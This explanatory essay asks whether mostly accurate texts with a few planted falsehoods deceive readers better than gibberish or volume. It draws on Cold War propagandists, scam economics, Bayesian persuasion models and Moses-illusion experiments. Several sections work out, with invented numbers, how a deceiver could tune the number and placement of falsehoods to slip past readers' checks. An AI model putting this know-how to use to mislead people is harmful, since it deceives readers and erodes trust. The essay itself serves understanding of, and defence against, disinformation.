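# Why Plausible Text With a Few Falsehoods Deceives Readers Better Than Gibberish

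## What the claim says and where it comes from

Disinformation is false or misleading information spread in order to deceive. Misinformation is the wider term, covering false or misleading information spread with any intention. Many people who study disinformation, and many who once produced it for governments, have long held that it works best when most of it is true. On this view, a convincing, largely accurate text with a few key errors is better at making readers believe a falsehood than a large volume of nonsense. The view is harder to assess than it looks because it combines several claims that need separate evidence.

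### Three versions of one paragraph

Suppose a heritage fund pays for repairs to bridges that opened before 1900, and the bridge in the fictional town of Ostrey opened in 1908. An officer at the fund reads one of several descriptions of the bridge before deciding on a grant.

> Ostrey Bridge opens its river by the second mason, whose arches cost eleven Tuesdays. Since the flood is lighter than the toll, the north bank has always been crossing.

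> Ostrey Bridge crosses the River Marl on three arches. Napoleon built it out of glass in one afternoon in 1898, and it is the longest bridge in the world.

> Ostrey Bridge crosses the River Marl on three stone arches. It opened in 1898. A flood carried off the north parapet in 1931, and the town rebuilt it the following spring.

The text about Tuesdays is *gibberish* because it has no coherent meaning, even though its grammar is correct. The claim about the glass bridge is a *blatant falsehood*, a clear, meaningful statement that most readers can see is false or very unlikely. The last version is accurate except for the opening date, which is ten years too early, and the grant depends on that date. The wrong date is a *seeded falsehood*, a false statement inside an otherwise accurate text. The whole text is a *partly false message*, which is any message that combines true statements with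 at least one false statement or interpretation.

The wrong date gets past the officer because of its *plausibility*, which means how well a statement fits what a reader already knows, whether or not it is true. To someone who has never been to Ostrey, 1898 and 1908 are equally plausible, but a local historian would notice the error immediately. It therefore makes little sense to call a text plausible without saying to whom.

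A description can also mislead the officer without a single false statement. If masons began cutting stone for the bridge in 1898, the description could mention that year and leave out when the bridge opened. *Selective facts* are true statements chosen or arranged so that readers draw a false conclusion. Misleading people this way on purpose is called *paltering*.

Researchers measure the effect of a message in two main ways. *Credibility* is how accurate and trustworthy readers judge the message to be. *Persuasion* is a measured change in what readers believe or favour after reading it. A message can persuade readers who don't find it credible, because someone can rate an article as dubious and still change their opinion slightly.

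Two findings from psychology also come up often in this subject. *Truth bias* is the tendency to accept statements as true unless something prompts doubt, so readers are likely to accept the version with the wrong date, where nothing prompts doubt. The *illusory truth effect* is the tendency to find a statement more believable after seeing it before. It fits the claim less well, since repetition might make a crude falsehood more believable as well as a subtle one.

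### Three comparisons in one claim

The paragraph with the wrong date is coherent and mostly true, while the Tuesdays paragraph is incoherent and neither true nor false. If the officer believes the coherent one, coherence alone could be the reason, so the result would not show that the accurate sentences helped persuade the officer.

Meaningful text is almost by definition better than gibberish at making the officer believe the 1898 date, since gibberish gives no date to believe. The comparison is less settled when the gibberish resembles sense. A page of technical vocabulary that nobody could follow might still impress a reader who blames himself for not understanding it.

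Another part of the claim compares partly false text with wholly false text when both are readable. Michael Hameleers gives a clear modern statement of this part in *Covid-19 disinformation*. In an online survey experiment, he and his colleagues found that German participants more readily believed a false narrative that stayed close to observable facts than one that was entirely made up. A fact-check also did less to correct the narrative that stayed closer to the facts. Both narratives were intelligible news stories, so the experiment did not test gibberish.

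Wholly false text can still be plausible, which complicates this comparison. Ostrey, its bridge, its flood and its parapet are all invented, so every sentence in the third version is untrue outside the example, but readers can't tell that from the wording. If an experiment compares a mild, partly false story with a wild invention, any difference may come from how wild the invention is. To show that true content itself helps a text deceive readers, the experimenter would have to compare a partly false text with a wholly false one that readers find just as plausible beforehand.

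A *volume strategy* relies on the number of messages, rather than the quality of each, to influence readers. Whether it works better than a single careful text depends on how many people see each message, how often they see it, and what the messages cost. A thousand clumsy posts giving the date as 1898 could in principle influence readers more than one good article, even if readers find each post less credible. An experiment in which each participant reads one text cannot show which approach works better.

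Evidence for one of these comparisons is not evidence for the others. Readers may prefer sense to nonsense but be no more receptive to a half-true story than to a well-made one that is entirely false. Even if they find the half-true story more credible, they may still be swayed by repetition.

### What a deceiver may want

The best strategy may also differ with the aim. At least four aims are worth separating.

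- Belief in a specific falsehood. One officer has to accept one date. The message needs to state the date clearly, and nothing around it should make her check. This is the case that fits the claim best.
- A changed attitude. Someone may want the people of Ostrey to turn against their council and not care which of a dozen stories does it. Persuasion matters more here than credibility, and selective facts may serve as well as any lie.
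- A text that stays unnoticed. A false date in a reference work does its damage only while nobody corrects it. That favours few errors and dull ones, at the price of a small readership.
- General confusion. The deceiver does not need anyone to believe anything in particular, only to doubt what they would otherwise have believed.

The last aim is most at odds with the claim, and it has a long record. Gentry (2022), writing on Soviet political warfare, cites Natalie Grant, a longtime student of the subject, who held that disinformation operations generally aimed either to damage enemies at home or abroad or to weaken the credibility of accurate reports. Kate Starbird makes a similar distinction in *The pandemic has spawned disinformation campaigns that blend truth, lies, and sincere beliefs* (2020). She writes that a single campaign may try to change opinion about one candidate or policy, while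 pervasive disinformation undermines democratic societies more deeply. Messages that contradict one another may not hurt a deceiver with this last aim, and the "firehose of falsehood" account of propaganda rests on that idea.

Attracting attention is a different problem from deceiving readers. In *A Fake-News Warning From a Former Propagandist*, the journalist Faye Flam notes that viral fake news often seems to spread because it is preposterous, whereas professional disinformation needs a core of logic and verifiable fact. An absurd story may spread further but convince fewer of the people it reaches.

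### From Tennyson to the Cold War

The idea was in circulation long before anyone tested it. In 1859 the magazine *Once a Week* printed Alfred Tennyson's poem *The Grandmother's Apology*, listed in his 1864 *Poetical Works* as "The Grandmother". An old woman remembers how her cousin Jenny slandered her seventy years before, and how the parson preached on it that week. He said that people can fight a complete lie openly, whereas "a lie which is part a truth is a harder matter to fight". His point is that a half-true story is harder for its victim to answer, not that the village believed it more readily.

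Professional propagandists turned the idea into a working method during the Second World War. Britain's secret Political Warfare Executive broadcast propaganda against Germany from radio stations that posed as German ones, directed by Sefton Delmer, a former journalist. Smithsonian magazine's *One of the Allies' Secret Weapons Against the Nazis* (2026) describes a mixture of dance music, real news from an abandoned German printing telegraph, the latest football results from the U-boat flotillas, and small distortions that slightly exaggerated the speed of Allied advances and the number of German casualties. Delmer told his staff "Cover, dirt, cover, cover, dirt, cover, dirt", and their unofficial motto was never to lie by accident.

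His colleague Richard Crossman, an academic who later became a government minister, drew a different lesson from the same war. According to the University of Warwick's *Crossman and psychological warfare*, Crossman held that propaganda must convince a hostile audience ready to dismiss it, and that what people at home thought of it was irrelevant. He liked to tell how the BBC's German news erred towards overstating British aircraft losses, as part of a policy of announcing Allied defeats before the Nazi propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, could. But he thought the art depended on selecting the truth, "with frequent tactical omissions, but not on perverting it". He doubted that Delmer's kind of broadcasting did much to change the course of the war. He thought the stations needed so much entertainment to hold their listeners that they probably kept German spirits up.

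The best-known version of the rule comes from Ladislav Bittman, who was deputy chief of the Czechoslovak intelligence service's disinformation department from 1964 to 1966 and defected in 1968. He defined disinformation as a manipulated message secretly introduced into an opponent's communication system to deceive the public or decision-makers (*Former Czech spy teaches ways to recognize disinformation*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1986). To succeed, he wrote, such a message must "at least partially correspond to reality or generally accepted views" (quoted by the historian Thomas Boghardt in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, 2009).

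The words after "or" let a message match what people already think instead of what is true, so Bittman's rule is about plausibility as much as truth. Boghardt's examples fit that reading. East German intelligence routinely spread false stories that West German politicians were former Nazis, and the KGB spread rumours that the FBI and CIA had a hand in President Kennedy's murder. Both drew on existing suspicions, though Boghardt adds that the Soviet side believed it was exposing a deeper truth. Bittman later told Flam that a story able to change the world has to be at least 60, 70 or even 80 percent true. It is hard to know whether such a percentage would count sentences, facts or something vaguer, so it is best taken as a practitioner's rule of thumb.

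American practice was similar. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had briefed reporters in Vietnam, described it in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tactic* (1985): "You take a fraction of reality and expand on it." In 1974, when he and his colleagues wanted Congress to send more aid, they spoke of Communist infiltration into the south in a way that led everyone to believe the forces there had grown by 60,000. They left out that another 60,000 had died, been captured or gone back. Snepp avoided outright falsehoods because they are the kind "you can usually be caught out on". He thought the method worked best on matters the press could not check, such as radio intercepts and spy photographs.

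These men agree on a good deal, but their agreement is weak evidence, even though they worked for opposing governments and had used the method professionally. Much of what the public knows about Delmer's stations comes from his own later stories, which Smithsonian magazine calls a confusing mix of fact and fiction. Bittman and Snepp also had reason to think well of the work they described. The men had little to compare the method with, because propagandists who discard implausible stories before release never learn how those stories would have done. A defector whom Boghardt quotes recalled that headquarters rejected most proposals for Soviet-bloc operations at the first stage, and that a panel then looked for weaknesses in the rest. The same defector said that the KGB ran hundreds of small traditional operations, such as forgeries, with rather limited impact.

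### Language models and the price of text

Until recently, a deceiver who wanted plausible text needed a person to write it. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, meaning a program that learns from a large body of writing to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam among its possible misuses, and warned that such technologies were lowering the cost of disinformation campaigns. The company held back the full model and released a much smaller one, then in May began releasing larger versions in stages.

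The debate that followed mixed fears about the quantity of generated text with fears about its quality. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* stressed that tools could now write convincing news articles in nearly any style within seconds. MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish* named both fake news and gibberish in its headline, and the model could produce either. OpenAI reported that it gave a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects, but it also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Much of its output was fluent from one sentence to the next but incoherent over a page, so a reader who skimmed could take it for ordinary prose.

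*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, a study from this period, gave three sizes of GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship and had each write the rest. Readers rated the smallest model's text much less credible than the *Times* article, but they rated the two larger models' text about as credible, and in one case more so. These results bear on the comparison between coherent and less coherent text, but credibility ratings do not show whether anyone believed something false as a result.

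The argument continued through the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and into 2021. Its main premise has since come true, and fluent text on almost any subject now costs next to nothing. In 2019 a deceiver with little money had to choose between a few good texts by human writers and many poor ones by machine. The same person can now produce many good ones, so the economic reason for using nonsense, that nothing else was cheap enough to produce in bulk, has largely gone.

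Readers still have limited attention, and they still trust few outlets. A deceiver also still has to know which fact a decision depends on, as the grant for Ostrey Bridge depends on a date. But readers could once take good prose as a sign that the writer had taken care over a text and perhaps knew the subject, and it is now very weak evidence of either.

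## The theory: why a mostly true text is hard to reject

This section relies mainly on four simple arithmetic models to show what would have to be true for the old propagandists to be right. Each model covers a different step in how a reader comes to believe a text. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of how real readers behave.

### Reach times acceptance

The number of people a campaign deceives is the number of texts, times the readers per text, times the share of readers who accept the falsehood. As an invented example, suppose a deceiver can produce either 1,000 crude texts or 10 careful ones. Each crude text gets 50 readers, and 0.1% of them accept the falsehood. Each careful text gets 500 readers, and 10% accept it. The crude texts deceive 50 people in total, and the careful ones deceive 500.

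The crude campaign gets 50 believers from 50,000 readings, while the careful one gets 500 from only 5,000, because readers are a hundred times as likely to accept the careful text.

If 1% of readers accepted the crude text, the two campaigns would do equally well. That is not a high bar, since 99 readers in 100 would still reject the text. Gibberish may never reach 1%, but a crude slogan with a clear meaning might.

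The calculations also assume that every text reaches the same number of people, but real campaigns vary widely in reach. Guess, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) studied 49 deceptive networks that operated around the 2020 US elections and reached at least 37 million Facebook users. Three of the networks accounted for over 70% of the users reached. When attention is that uneven, publishing many texts gives a campaign more chances that one will spread widely. If one of the thousand crude texts happened to reach a million people, it would convince 1,000 of them at the same 0.1% acceptance rate, twice as many as the whole careful campaign.

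Whether readers accept a text need not depend on how much of it is true. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) paid students to record short videos describing either a real news story or one they had made up. Online viewers, who knew that half the videos were false and earned money for guessing correctly, believed the true ones 56% of the time and the false ones almost as often, 52% of the time. The students had expected 67% and 51%, so those telling the truth overestimated their advantage.

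A deceiver with a good language model no longer has to choose between care and volume, and can produce 1,000 careful texts. Even if each text has only 50 readers, 10% acceptance gives 5,000 believers, ten times the result of the careful campaign. Scam emails offer a rough parallel. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* describes a test on 112 people, in which 37% clicked on emails written by the language model GPT-4, 74% on emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules, and 62% on emails that combined the two methods. Using GPT-4 alone was less effective than using the expert rules, but it cut the cost drastically. Clicking on a link is different from believing a false claim, though, and a deceiver with many texts still has to find readers for them.

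### Spot checks

Suppose the description of Ostrey Bridge grows into a leaflet with 40 separate claims. The officer at the heritage fund has time to check three, which she picks at random. She recognizes any false claim she checks, and finding even one makes her reject the whole leaflet. If she finds none, she believes all of it. These rules and numbers are again invented.

Suppose a reader checks three of a text's 40 claims at random. If only one claim is false, such as an opening date, she has a 37/40, or 92.5%, chance of missing it. If 20 claims are false, the chance that she finds none of them is 20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38, or about 11.5%.

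| False claims among 40 | Chance that three checks miss them all | Average number of falsehoods she ends up believing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 78.6% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 41.1% | 4.1 |
| 20 | 11.5% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 1.2% | 0.4 |

The accurate claims help the false one here by using up the officer's checks, not by persuading her of anything. Adding more of them therefore makes the falsehood harder to catch. In a leaflet of 400 claims, a single falsehood would escape three checks 99.25% of the time.

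The last column gives less support to the propagandists' rule. A leaflet with 10 false claims fails more often than not, but when it gets through, the officer believes all 10. If k of a leaflet's n claims are false and the officer makes c checks, the officer believes roughly k(1 − k/n)^c falsehoods on average. This peaks at k = n/(c + 1), which is 10 for 40 claims and three checks. A deceiver who cared only about the number of falsehoods believed would therefore make a quarter of the leaflet false, which is well over a few errors.

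The rule also requires that one falsehood matter much more than the rest. If the wrong date is worth ten times as much to the deceiver as any other false claim, the best number of falsehoods is three, the date and two others. If the date is worth only five times as much, the best number is seven. If it is worth more than twelve times as much, the deceiver should falsify only the date.

The number of checks matters just as much. If the officer checks nothing, the formula peaks at 40, and the best leaflet is entirely false. So this argument for mixing in the truth only works if readers check at least a little. Truth bias suggests that many readers don't check until something prompts them. If so, accuracy helps by giving them no reason to check. Napoleon's glass bridge, for example, fails because it prompts the officer to look up the other claims.

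The weakest assumption is that she picks her checks at random. Her decision depends on the opening date, so she has most reason to look that up, and if she does, the leaflet will fail however many accurate sentences it contains about parapets. Deceivers often face this problem because the claim they most need believed is the one the reader cares about most. One way round it is to use material the reader can't check, such as the radio intercepts and spy photographs that Snepp preferred, which the press could not verify.

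A large readership is another danger for the deceiver. If ten officers each check three claims independently, the chance that none of them finds the wrong date is about 46%. With a hundred officers, it is about 0.04%. Someone will probably catch a single falsehood planted in a widely read text. Whether the deception still works then depends on whether that person can warn the others, who may also have heard false alarms about true claims.

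### Trust built by accuracy

A text can also gain credibility from the true claims that a reader does check. Suppose the officer thinks the Ostrey leaflet is equally likely to come from a careful publisher, 98% of whose claims are true, or a sloppy one, 70% of whose claims are true. She then expects any given claim to be true with probability 84%, the average of the two. The publishers and their percentages are invented.

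She checks five claims and all five are true. A careful publisher would pass that test about 90% of the time (0.98 multiplied by itself five times), and a sloppy one about 17% of the time. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, weighs the two possibilities by how well each predicted the result:

0.904 / (0.904 + 0.168) ≈ 0.84

She is now 84% sure that the publisher is careful. Her estimate of the chance that the next claim is true, which by coincidence was also 84%, rises to about 94%. If the next claim is the false opening date, she will give it that same chance of being true because of five facts that have nothing to do with the date.

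The same arithmetic explains why a deceiver would use few falsehoods. If the officer's sixth check turns up an error, her confidence that the publisher is careful falls from 84% to 26%, and she gives the next claim only a 77% chance of being true, which is lower than before she checked anything. The publisher would need about eight more confirmed truths to restore her earlier confidence. Its good record still helps, since an error on her first check would have lowered her confidence to 6%.

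This model leaves out the deceiver, who chooses where to be wrong, whereas both publishers make their mistakes at random. Suppose the officer allows a 10% chance that the leaflet comes from a schemer, who is always accurate on matters she can check and always false on the date, and splits the remaining 90% equally between the careful and the sloppy publisher. After five confirmed truths, the chance of a schemer rises from 10% to about 17%, because a schemer passes such tests every time. Her confidence in the date rises only from 76% to 78%. For a reader who considers this possibility, accuracy about arches is almost no evidence of accuracy about dates. The deception depends on her not considering a schemer, or thinking one too unlikely to matter.

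A reputation for honesty may not require much honesty. *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026) simulates 50 agents who gossip about how honest the others are. Each listener uses Bayes's rule to weigh a message by the speaker's reputation and by how surprising the message is. A lying agent estimates what the listener already believes and departs from it only a little. Each lie has a 10% chance of being given away by a sign like a blush. The researchers then added a propagandist that never tells the truth and wants everyone to think it honest. It succeeded when agents kept returning to familiar topics, which the researchers attribute to repeated exposure and echo chambers. Every liar in the simulation stayed close to what listeners already thought, so the result does not test Bittman's advice to match accepted views.

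### Persuading a reader who knows the method

The deceiver in the officer's case benefited from something the officer did not know. But *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a persuader can benefit even when the audience knows exactly what the persuader is doing.

They imagine a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is more likely innocent than guilty. With a perfect investigation, she convicts only the guilty 30%. But the prosecutor may choose which tests to run and which witnesses to call, as long as he reports the results honestly.

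The prosecutor's best design always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and gives it three times in seven for an innocent one. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty get a guilty result, and so do 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge therefore sees 60 guilty results, half of them correct. At even odds she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts, as the prosecutor prefers. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

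The judge acts on a guilty result only because all 30 guilty defendants are among the 60 people the test calls guilty. If the test returned "guilty" at random, the judge would ignore it. The 30 correct results therefore allow the test to include 30 false ones, one for each guilty defendant. For this to work, the test has to clear the other 40 people, whom the prosecutor would rather convict.

The stricter the reader's standards, the less falsehood a text can mix with the truth and still be believed. If the judge insisted on being 75% sure, the prosecutor could mix only 10 wrong results with 30 correct ones, and the conviction rate would fall to 40%. Robertson studied judges who regard a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal, and found that the prosecutor still gains when this aversion is extreme, as long as he does not underestimate it.

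The prosecutor example is only partly like disinformation. A key assumption in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model is that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal a result once he has it. He misleads by choosing what to investigate, which is closer to selecting facts than to inserting a falsehood. The judge is also not deceived in the ordinary sense, because she correctly believes that half the defendants with guilty results are innocent.

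The scheme depends on honest reporting. A prosecutor free to say anything would call every defendant guilty, so the word would carry no information and the judge would acquit everyone. Economists call this cheap talk. Frechette (2017) distinguishes it from disclosure, where the sender also has no prior commitment but can only send messages the receiver can verify. Such a sender can stay silent but not lie, like someone who palters. A wary reader can still learn from what is left out. If the officer knows that the applicants must have the opening date, its absence from the application is a bad sign.

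Real sources usually fall between total honesty and cheap talk. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines a sender who can sometimes dictate the report, while the audience cannot tell which reports are genuine. Suppose the prosecutor can dictate the result in a fifth of cases, and always dictates "guilty". That puts 14 innocent people among the guilty results. He can make the genuine test stricter so that it adds only 16 more, and the judge will still convict 60% of defendants. On these assumptions, adjusting the test keeps the conviction rate at 60% until he dictates more than three-sevenths of the results, about 43%. Beyond that point, the guilty results contain more innocent people than guilty ones however strict the test is, and the judge stops convicting altogether.

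The theory also assumes an audience that understands how the information is generated and responds to it rationally, as Kamenica (2019) explains in a later review. People who come across an unsigned article don't know how often its author tells the truth. A station with a regular audience, like the ones Delmer ran, fits the theory better, because listeners could compare its football results and war news with what they learned elsewhere.

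### When an implausible message pays

The models so far treat every believer, or every falsehood believed, as a gain for the deceiver. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2012) considered a deceiver for whom some believers are a loss. He asked why emails promising a share of an African fortune kept naming Nigeria, the one country many people already associated with the scam. In an online catalogue of such emails, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. The scammers were already inventing details such as dead ministers and secret deposit boxes, so they could surely have named a different country.

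Herley's explanation is that most of a scammer's costs come after the first email. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies needs days or weeks of correspondence. Herley uses the term "false positives" for people who reply, keep the correspondence going and then back out, and the scammer loses money on them. An absurd opening email keeps most of them from replying.

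In an invented example, a plausible email draws 10,000 replies, and 100 of the people who reply eventually pay $1,000 each. An absurd email draws 200 replies, and 50 of the people who reply pay $1,000 each. If handling each reply costs $20, the plausible email brings in $100,000 and costs $200,000, for a loss of $100,000. The absurd one brings in $50,000 and costs $4,000, for a profit of $46,000.

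In Herley's model, if attacking a person costs C and a successful attack gains G, attacking everyone is profitable only when the share of people it would succeed on exceeds C/(G + C). If that share is 1%, the gain must be at least 99 times the cost. The attacker must be more selective when likely victims are rarer. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost and the attacker can tell good prospects from bad reasonably well. This attacker should pursue about 82% of the likely victims when they make up a tenth of the population, but only 34% when they make up a hundredth.

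This is an exception to the propagandists' rule, though a narrower one than it may appear. Herley accepts that a less outlandish email would almost certainly draw more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay. He argues that the absurd email earns more even though it deceives fewer people, but he has no data on profits. *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a commentary published by Cognition and Culture, points out that Herley counted which emails scammers send, not which ones succeed. The Nigerian emails might come mostly from beginners who copy a famous formula and rarely earn anything. A scam set in Nigeria also suits scammers who live there, since they may need local documents, bank accounts or an accomplice to play a government minister. The commentary suggests checking where the senders are, because if people elsewhere take the trouble to pose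 as Nigerians, that would be some evidence for Herley's argument.

Cheap AI removes much of the reason for the filter. In *LLMs and Phishing* (2023), an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued that scams were limited by the labour of persuading people who replied, and that chatbots could take over that work. In the invented example, if a chatbot handled each reply for 20 cents, the plausible email would make $98,000 and the absurd one just under $50,000. The plausible email makes more money once each reply costs less than about $5.

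Most disinformation has no second stage in which its author must spend effort on each reader. If a reader half believes a false story about a bridge and later rejects it, the author loses nothing. Filtering out such readers would matter to someone recruiting for a movement, who has to spend time on each newcomer and wants only those who will stay.

### When volume works without belief

A more serious challenge to the claim comes from models in which bad texts can work even if nobody believes them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader's feed contains 100 posts a day, one of which accurately reports that Ostrey Bridge opened in 1908. She has time to read 20, chosen at random, so she has a 20% chance of seeing the report. If someone who wants to hide the date adds 900 junk posts, her chance falls to 2%, even though she believes none of them.

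Quality still matters here, for a different reason. The longer a junk post takes to dismiss, the better it hides the report. If the junk is gibberish that she can recognise in a tenth of the time it takes to read a real post, going through the whole feed takes as long as reading 190 real posts instead of 1,000. Her chance of reaching the report is then about 10.5%, roughly five times what it would be if she had to read every junk post in full. If a filter deletes the junk before she sees it, her chance returns to 20%.

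Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, worked out a version of this in which every statement is true. A seller must disclose an awkward fact about a product to a buyer with limited attention. The seller's best response is to palter by including so much irrelevant information that the buyer never reaches the fact that would change her mind. Persson also considers many senders competing for one person's attention. As sending becomes easier, senders with less to offer join in and the average quality falls. At first the receiver sorts good from bad, but eventually that is not worth the effort and she picks at random. A careful deceiver should dislike that outcome, since good prose no longer attracts extra readers. In McAdams (2026), *Economic Epidemiology of Ideas*, the environment can tip into a state where truth and attention are both much lower and the producers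 of ideas earn much less.

Some theorists treat bad information as noise, like static on a telephone line. *How fake news can turn against its spreader* (2025) distinguishes passive disinformation, which adds unbiased noise, from active disinformation, which adds biased noise. If a thousand posts gave random opening dates for the bridge, some too early and some too late, the errors would tend to cancel out. Readers would take longer to settle on 1908, but the errors would not push them toward 1898. *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians* (2021) finds that purely random disinformation slows the public down, but only while people are unaware of it. Once they know roughly how much false material is circulating, they can discount what they read, even if they can't tell which items are false. Noise can therefore help a deceiver who wants confusion or delay, but it is no use to one who needs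 the officer to believe a particular date.

*Controlling Collective Attention* presents a related model in which politicians choose how to spread a limited amount of disclosure over many subjects. Citizens interpret the same data differently, and they disagree most when disclosure is spread thinly, so they cannot coordinate to hold anyone to account. Politicians with something to hide therefore flood the public with shallow information.

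Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, directly compared volume with other tactics. They simulated a social network based on the follower links of about 10,000 Twitter accounts. Each simulated user had a short feed and reshared posts according to how appealing, popular and recent they were. Fake accounts posted only low-quality material, and the researchers measured how much this lowered the average quality of the posts real users saw. When the fake accounts' posts got 64 times the exposure of ordinary ones, quality dropped to a little under 70% of its normal level. When every fake post was as appealing as possible, it dropped to about 70%. Combining the two tactics lowered quality only slightly more than using either alone.

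Getting real users to follow the fake accounts did far more damage. When each real user had a 10% chance of following each fake account, quality fell to less than half, and with all three tactics together it fell to 30%. Filippo Menczer's group at Indiana University ran the simulation, which measured what people see, not what they come to believe. "Appeal" in the simulation means how likely users are to pass a post on, which is not the same as plausibility. Still, neither quality nor quantity mattered as much in the simulation as having an audience. Stuff's *swarms of ai bots can sway people* (2026), written by a researcher who ran simulations of this kind, adds that AI agents that infiltrate a group can create the illusion that most of its members agree.

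The simulation by Kainz and colleagues suggests that such an advantage might be fragile. Their propagandist succeeded when agents chose to talk about subjects they already heard about often, because that gave it the repeated exposure it needed. When agents picked topics at random, its influence collapsed in every type of network the researchers tried, although it told the same kind of lies and listeners judged them in the same way.

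## Experiments on whether readers notice planted errors

The spot-check model assumed that the officer recognizes any false claim she checks. Psychologists have been testing something close to that assumption since 1981 by planting errors in questions and stories, and a medical journal has done the same with research papers. Readers often miss an error even when they know the fact it contradicts, and they miss more when the errors are close to the truth.

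### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, although most know that in the Bible Noah took them. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson warned volunteers that some questions might be impossible to answer, then asked them four questions with mistakes like this one. The volunteers overlooked the mistake 52.3% of the time, although they knew the relevant facts. The effect became known as the *Moses illusion*.

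Erickson and Mattson then moved the wrong name to the front ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked whether the sentence was true or false. People still accepted 26.5% of the false sentences. The new wording drew attention to the name, but the task had also changed, and being asked to judge truth may itself make people more careful. People missed the wrong name more often when it was closer in meaning to the right one, and an unrelated name such as Nixon made the illusion disappear. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews later studies, which found that the illusion is less common among experts on the subject, people reading text that is hard to process, and people exposed to a fishy smell.

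The usual explanation is *partial matching*. Readers check whether a sentence roughly fits what they remember, rather than comparing every word. When the animals, the ark, the pairs and an Old Testament leader nearly all fit a story they know, they answer from that story. They can therefore miss the error when the leader named is Moses, but they notice it when the name is Nixon, who doesn't fit the story.

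In 1991, Reder and Kusbit found evidence against the idea that people notice the slip and politely answer the question they think the speaker meant. They told some people to take questions literally, so that the right response to the Moses question was "can't say", and told others to ignore small mistakes and answer "two". If people normally spot the slip and then forgive it, the literal task should be easier because it skips the second step. But people were faster and more accurate when they could ignore mistakes.

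Speckmann and Unkelbach included "can't say" among the four possible answers to every question. Their 98 students answered 40 questions, half of them altered to contain an error, and on average still answered 9.74 of the 20 altered ones as if nothing were wrong. Another experiment, with 200 people online, ended by testing whether each person knew the relevant facts, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark. When the researchers counted only the facts each person had shown they knew, the rate of such answers fell from 54% to 52%, so ignorance explains very little of the effect.

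Money did not remove the illusion either. In two further experiments with 613 students, the best-paid group gained 30 cents for each right answer, lost 30 cents for each wrong one, and could skip questions without penalty. A perfect score earned €12 on top of a €4 fee. Students paid only the flat fee overlooked the mistake in an average of 8.92 of 20 altered questions, compared with 7.78 for the best-paid students. The trend was statistically significant in only one experiment, but it held when the researchers pooled the two. Most of the improvement seems to have come from caution, since the best-paid students skipped more questions but did not give significantly more correct answers. The researchers calculated that they paid about €4 for each Moses answer they prevented. The stakes were small, but if laziness caused the illusion, they should have reduced it more.

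People who answer "two" have not come to believe that Moses built the ark. If asked directly who built it, they would probably say Noah. The illusion shows only that readers don't always use what they know. So the local historian in the Ostrey example, who knows that the bridge opened in 1908, might still read past "1898" in a sentence that is mainly about arches. The officer never knew the date and so has nothing in memory to compare it with.

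The illusion also weakens the case for the propagandists' rule under spot checks. If the officer recognizes only half of the false claims she checks, a leaflet with one false claim among 40 would survive three checks 96% of the time instead of 92.5%, while a leaflet with 20 false claims would survive 42% of the time instead of 11.5%. For a deceiver who wants her to believe as many falsehoods as possible, the best number of false claims doubles from 10 to 20. A deceiver can therefore gain by adding falsehoods when checking is inattentive, as long as each one is about as close to the truth as Moses is to Noah, so these experiments support keeping errors small more than they support keeping them few.

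### Errors that readers take away from stories

Other psychologists have tested whether readers later repeat an error they have read. Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues gave people short stories that included general knowledge. Some versions correctly named Roger Bannister as the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and others named Jesse Owens. On a later quiz, people who had read the wrong version were more likely to give the wrong answer than people whose story didn't mention the record. This happened with well-known facts as well as obscure ones, and some readers said they had known the false "fact" before the experiment.

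*Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) reports that most attempts to stop readers from relying on planted errors have failed. Researchers have warned readers about errors before and after reading, slowed the text down, had people read it more than once and even marked the doubtful statements. Some of these measures made readers rely on the errors more. Prior knowledge gave little protection either. *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026) describes an experiment by Fazio and colleagues in which people answered simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest, and in a later session read stories that got some of the answers wrong. Afterwards they accepted wrong answers to questions they had earlier answered correctly.

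Rapp and colleagues tried a different remedy. They wrote versions of a 19-page story about a kidnapping in which the characters chat about everyday matters. Each copy included 16 claims, half of them false. In one scene, a character claims, citing a newspaper article, that frequent toothbrushing causes gum disease. Thirty other students, asked beforehand to choose between the true and false versions of each claim, chose the true one 92% of the time on average.

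Twenty-eight students read the story, spent seven and a half minutes on puzzles and then judged whether statements were true in everyday life. They misjudged 14.5% of the statements when the story had given the true version and 29.4% when it had given the false one. Students who read an unrelated story also misjudged 14.5%, so the true claims had no measurable effect on accuracy and the false ones doubled the error rate.

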